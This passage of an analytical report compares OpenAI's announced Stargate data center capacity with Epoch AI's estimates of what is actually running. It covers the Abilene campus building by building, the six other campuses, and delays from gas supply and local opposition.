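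At either size, this one lease is comparable to the 10 GW that OpenAI attached to the January 2025 promise, but very little of it is due within the original four years. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, delivered mostly through the local utility's existing equipment. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction runs through 2032. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

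OpenAI will start paying for each part only when it is ready, so the lease can add a great deal to its obligations but barely change a spending total that runs through 2030. Other companies carry much of the risk until then. Nvidia is supporting SB Energy's credit for the first 4.25 GW. According to Deutscher, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia has also agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes it.

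Eight gigawatts over six years at this campus is an average of about 26 MW a week. To build a gigawatt a week, OpenAI would need 39 campuses like this one under construction at the same time, and would have to replace each one with a new project as it was finished.

### Altman's latest remarks

Altman appears to have last clearly restated the weekly goal in a post on X on October 29, 2025, the day after the livestream. He wrote that OpenAI would like to build a gigawatt a week "at a greatly reduced cost relative to today", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*. In 2026, OpenAI gave investors totals for 2030 rather than a weekly rate.

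Exactly a year later, he discussed building speed again in an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI would focus its robotics program on data centers and that "self-replicating" data centers were "within grasp". Presumably he meant that AI running in one data center would direct the robots that build the next. He had listed robotics among the factory's requirements from the start, in September 2025, and a month later he said OpenAI would have to turn its robotics work toward building data centers "instead of doing all the other things".

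## How much was running at each date, compared with what was promised?

OpenAI announced on April 29, 2026 that it had secured more than 10 GW of capacity. On that date, only two buildings were fully operating at the seven US campuses it was developing with Oracle and SoftBank. Both were at Abilene, and together they had about 0.3 GW of facility power. By early December the whole Abilene campus was probably running, at about 1.2 GW. None of the other six campuses had a working building as of Epoch AI's latest report on each. These figures exclude computing power that OpenAI rents elsewhere.

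### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Most of the figures for what is running come from Epoch AI, because the companies publish theirs only occasionally. Epoch's researchers compare satellite images to see when builders clear the land, put on roofs and install equipment. They estimate power from the cooling equipment, which limits how much computing a building can do because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate their capacity from the specifications of similar products, and subtract an allowance for heat from other sources to get the IT power. They then multiply that by a factor, usually 1.2 or 1.4 depending on who runs the site, to get the facility power.

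If a company discloses how many chips a building holds, Epoch AI multiplies that number by the power each chip's server draws and adds 14% for other computing equipment. It trusts this method more. Permits and other filings help identify the number of buildings, the backup generators and the planned completion dates.

Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 1,000 MW usually has between 700 and 1,400 MW. The group once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. The estimates also describe the most a site can draw, and Epoch AI says average use is typically 60–80% of that.

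Abilene's size is fairly certain because the developer, Crusoe, disclosed both the power and the number of chips per building. The dates are harder to determine because a finished building looks much the same from above whether or not the chips inside are running, so the researchers have to rely on clues such as how many cars are parked outside.

### Abilene, building by building

That difficulty led to an error in April 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, put Abilene at 0.6 GW of facility power, with four of the eight buildings running. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked finished in an image from March 24. But on April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matches two buildings of 103 MW each. The next day Epoch AI cut its figure to 0.3 GW and moved the campus's projected completion from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. It did not remove a sentence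 describing four buildings as working, so the corrected report contradicts itself.

The table follows Epoch AI's current record of the site. The facility power is the number of buildings multiplied by 147 MW.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Facility power | OpenAI's announcements around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None, land clearing begins | 0 | 0 | None |
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 0.15 GW | Nearly 7 GW planned (September 23), over 8 GW planned (October 30) |
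| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 0.29 GW | "Well beyond halfway" to 10 GW planned (January 21) |
| April 22, 2026 | 2 | 206 MW | 0.29 GW | Over 10 GW secured (April 29) |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 (estimate) | 412 MW | 0.59 GW | None |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 0.88 GW | About 8 GW of IT power leased in Ohio (August 17) |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 (estimate) | 824 MW | 1.18 GW | None |

At the time of the April announcement, the operating capacity at these campuses was about 3% of the 10 GW that OpenAI said it had secured. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the 10 GW included contracts with companies such as Amazon whose data centers are not in the table, but it is still a fair measure of how far construction lagged behind the contracts.

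Oracle's figures suggest the May estimate was slightly early. In June, Oracle said it had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity and would deliver another 35% over the next three months, The Next Web reported. That 42% is about 346 MW, or between three and four buildings. On September 10, Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 75% of the capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. This was just short of the 77% Oracle had forecast.

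Magouyrk also said Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene in the quarter that ended in August, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. Crusoe has said that each building holds 50,000 chips. Those numbers imply that Oracle had delivered about a quarter of the campus's chips, enough for two buildings, by the end of February, so Epoch AI was right to correct its April figure.

The November figure is the least certain. Oracle has given no date for the last two buildings, and the newest high-resolution image in the record is from July. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 in March 2026 looked roughly like Building 3 in September 2025, and that Building 3 had needed another seven months. But the same record shows that Building 3 opened in late May, nearly eight months after the September image. On that schedule, Building 8 would have opened in the second half of November. The whole campus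 was therefore probably running by early December, but nobody has confirmed it.

Even so, Abilene finished later than expected. In March 2026, Oracle said the site "remains on schedule". Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) reported that the remaining six buildings were due in mid-2026, and two of them were at least two months late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power, which requires seven buildings, in July 2026. These delays are modest for a campus that went from cleared land to about 1.2 GW in two and a half years. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranked Abilene as the third largest operating AI data center in the world.

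### The other six campuses

The seven campuses total more than 9 GW of facility power, and Epoch AI expects most of the unfinished capacity to be completed in the last quarter of 2028.

| Site | Planned facility power | Planned IT power | Latest state Epoch AI reported | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 1,400 MW | Steel going up for three of ten buildings (April 2026) | November 2028 |
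| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 1,750 MW | Structural work, no finished roofs (June 2026) | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 857 MW | Steel and roofing going up for the first building (March 2026) | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 902 MW | Two of four buildings about half roofed (July 2026) | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 988 MW | Groundwork for the first of three buildings (March 2026) | End of 2028 |
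| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | No estimate | Some land cleared (April 2026) | Unknown |

Shackelford County is the only one of the six with a projected date for each building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the first building will start operating in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. Epoch AI adds six months to the construction dates in state filings to allow for installing and testing equipment. The developer, Vantage, had said it would hand over the first building in late 2026, but the filing now gives February 2027. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* gives the campus's size as 2.58 GW, but this is the gross capacity of its power supply, which is nearly twice its IT power.

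The completion date for the New Mexico campus has slipped further. When the partners announced the site in September 2025, Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gave an expected delivery date in 2026. Cleanview found no above-ground construction there as of April 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* puts completion at the end of 2028, a year after the date in the site's stormwater permit, because so much work remained in June.

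The completion date for the Wisconsin campus, by contrast, has not changed. The companies promised 2028 from the start, according to Capacity's *OpenAI, Oracle, Vantage launch data centre campus in Wisconsin* (2025), and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* still gives that year. Work on the Michigan campus began slightly early. Reuters reported that construction would begin in early 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* dates the first land clearing to December 4, 2025.

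Epoch AI projects that four of the campuses will be completed on December 31, 2028, about three weeks before the four years promised at the White House run out. It chose these dates cautiously. For Milam County, for example, it estimated about January 2028 from its usual construction times, then added a year because delays are more common than early finishes. In Michigan, the local utility is due to supply full power in December 2027 but can take a year longer. The partners could therefore finish most of the construction by January 2029 if nothing else goes wrong.

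The seven campuses would still fall somewhat short of 10 GW, at about 9.3 GW plus whatever SoftBank builds in Lordstown. They would fall much further short of $500 billion. Epoch AI has records for every campus except Lordstown, and its cost estimates for those six add up to about $255 billion. Part of the gap comes from Epoch AI's lower price per gigawatt. It estimates $66 billion for the New Mexico campus, while Bisnow reported $165 billion. Without the companies' accounts, it is hard to say how much of the $500 billion these campuses will use.

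### The dates for Lordstown and Milam County

In September 2025, the partners said that SoftBank's Lordstown site would open in 2026 and that its two sites, Lordstown and Milam County, would together reach 1.5 GW in about March 2027. These are the most specific construction dates the partners have given for any site outside Abilene.

SoftBank will almost certainly miss the Lordstown date. In April 2026, Epoch AI found some cleared land there but no large-scale data center construction, and the community has since banned future data centers. The first Abilene building took sixteen months from land clearing, and less than a month of 2026 remains. Neither SoftBank nor OpenAI appears to have announced an opening. The site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn make AI servers and other data center equipment, and a small data center inside or beside it could have opened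 without much notice.

The March 2027 deadline has not passed, but the partners are very unlikely to meet it. Epoch AI expects no more than 0.3 GW from Lordstown, so to meet the deadline, the partners would also need the full 1.2 GW in Milam County running by then. In March 2026, six months after the announcement and a year before the deadline, workers there were still putting up the first building.

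Data Center Map's *Stargate Milam County* cites a filing that gave October 15 as the completion date for the first Milam County building, which is about the size of one building at Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, sites so far have typically taken two to two and a half years to go from cleared land to 1 GW.

The first building could still open on time by the looser standard OpenAI set in January 2026, when it said that SB Energy's first facilities would enter service "starting in 2026" without naming a campus. In the September statement, the partners said only that the two sites "could" reach 1.5 GW, so missing that target would show that they were too optimistic, but it would not break a firm commitment.

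### What moved the dates

In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped a possible 600 MW expansion next to the Abilene campus after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. This is the best-known setback, but it did not delay any of the campus's eight buildings.

Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its reply was about the existing campus and the 4.5 GW agreement, and it did not deny that the expansion was off (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026). Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, then confirmed that OpenAI had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations" (The Deep Dive, *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate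 Leadership as Financing Falters*).

OpenAI had a practical reason to turn down the expansion. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information reported that the site would not have power for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling a much more efficient generation of chips. The Information also reported that OpenAI had declined the expansion weeks earlier, and that Oracle kept pursuing it for another customer before giving up. Microsoft later took a 900 MW site next door.

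In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some of its data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Oracle denied this and said it was on track to meet its commitments. Epoch AI expects all of Oracle's unfinished campuses to reach full size in late 2028, but the contract dates are not public, so Epoch AI's dates can't confirm or rule out a delay.

The New Mexico campus has the most serious known obstacle, its gas supply. Oracle gave up its plan for gas turbines under public pressure and chose fuel cells, which also run on natural gas and need a new pipeline about 27 kilometers long. SemiAnalysis estimated in July 2026 that the supply problems could delay the project by one to two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026).

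The pipeline would connect on land owned by the state, which had refused permission twice, most recently on July 14. The pipeline company had also failed to get quick approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and a full review takes 18 to 24 months. Meanwhile, trucks could bring in only enough liquefied gas for 100 to 200 MW, and even 100 MW would need about 55 tankers a day. The fuel cells still lacked an air permit in mid-July.

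If the full review began in mid-2026, approval would come between late 2027 and mid-2028, and the company would then have to build the pipeline. Finishing by the end of 2028, as Epoch AI projects, would be possible but tight. Epoch AI based that date on the stormwater permit and the state of construction, so it may not fully allow for the gas problem. The New Mexico campus is the largest of the seven, and a delay of even a few months there would leave about a quarter of the seven campuses' planned IT power unfinished in January 2029.

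The effect of local opposition on the schedule is harder to measure in months. Besides the ban in Lordstown, residents have fought the Michigan campus, where OpenAI and its partners have promised a cooling system that uses about as much water as an office building and $10 million for a recreation center. The issue became national in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, when candidates who wanted to restrict data centers won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio.

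OpenAI's executives met the next day to discuss whether to revise their expectations for 2027 computing capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). They announced no cuts or postponements. On November 6, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep expanding and work on its relations with local communities to get the computing power it needs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

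The 2027 expectations were ambitious even before the elections. In April, OpenAI had told investors to expect capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts that year. The seven campuses could not supply that much even if they all opened a year early, and Epoch AI gives firm 2027 dates for only three buildings, at Shackelford County, with 420 MW of IT power. OpenAI therefore needs a lot of capacity from other sites. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was looking for data centers of just 20 to 30 MW to meet immediate demand while the larger projects lagged.

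OpenAI also responded to the election results with new policies on November 5. ABC News linked them to Democratic candidates' concerns about data centers (*OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections*, 2026). OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its energy and infrastructure, publish its water and electricity use, and stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Gioino argued that the elections had made building more expensive but had not stopped it (*The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, 2026). The promises on costs and disclosure cover future campuses that OpenAI will own and operate, so they may do little to ease opposition at the seven campuses, which other companies are building.
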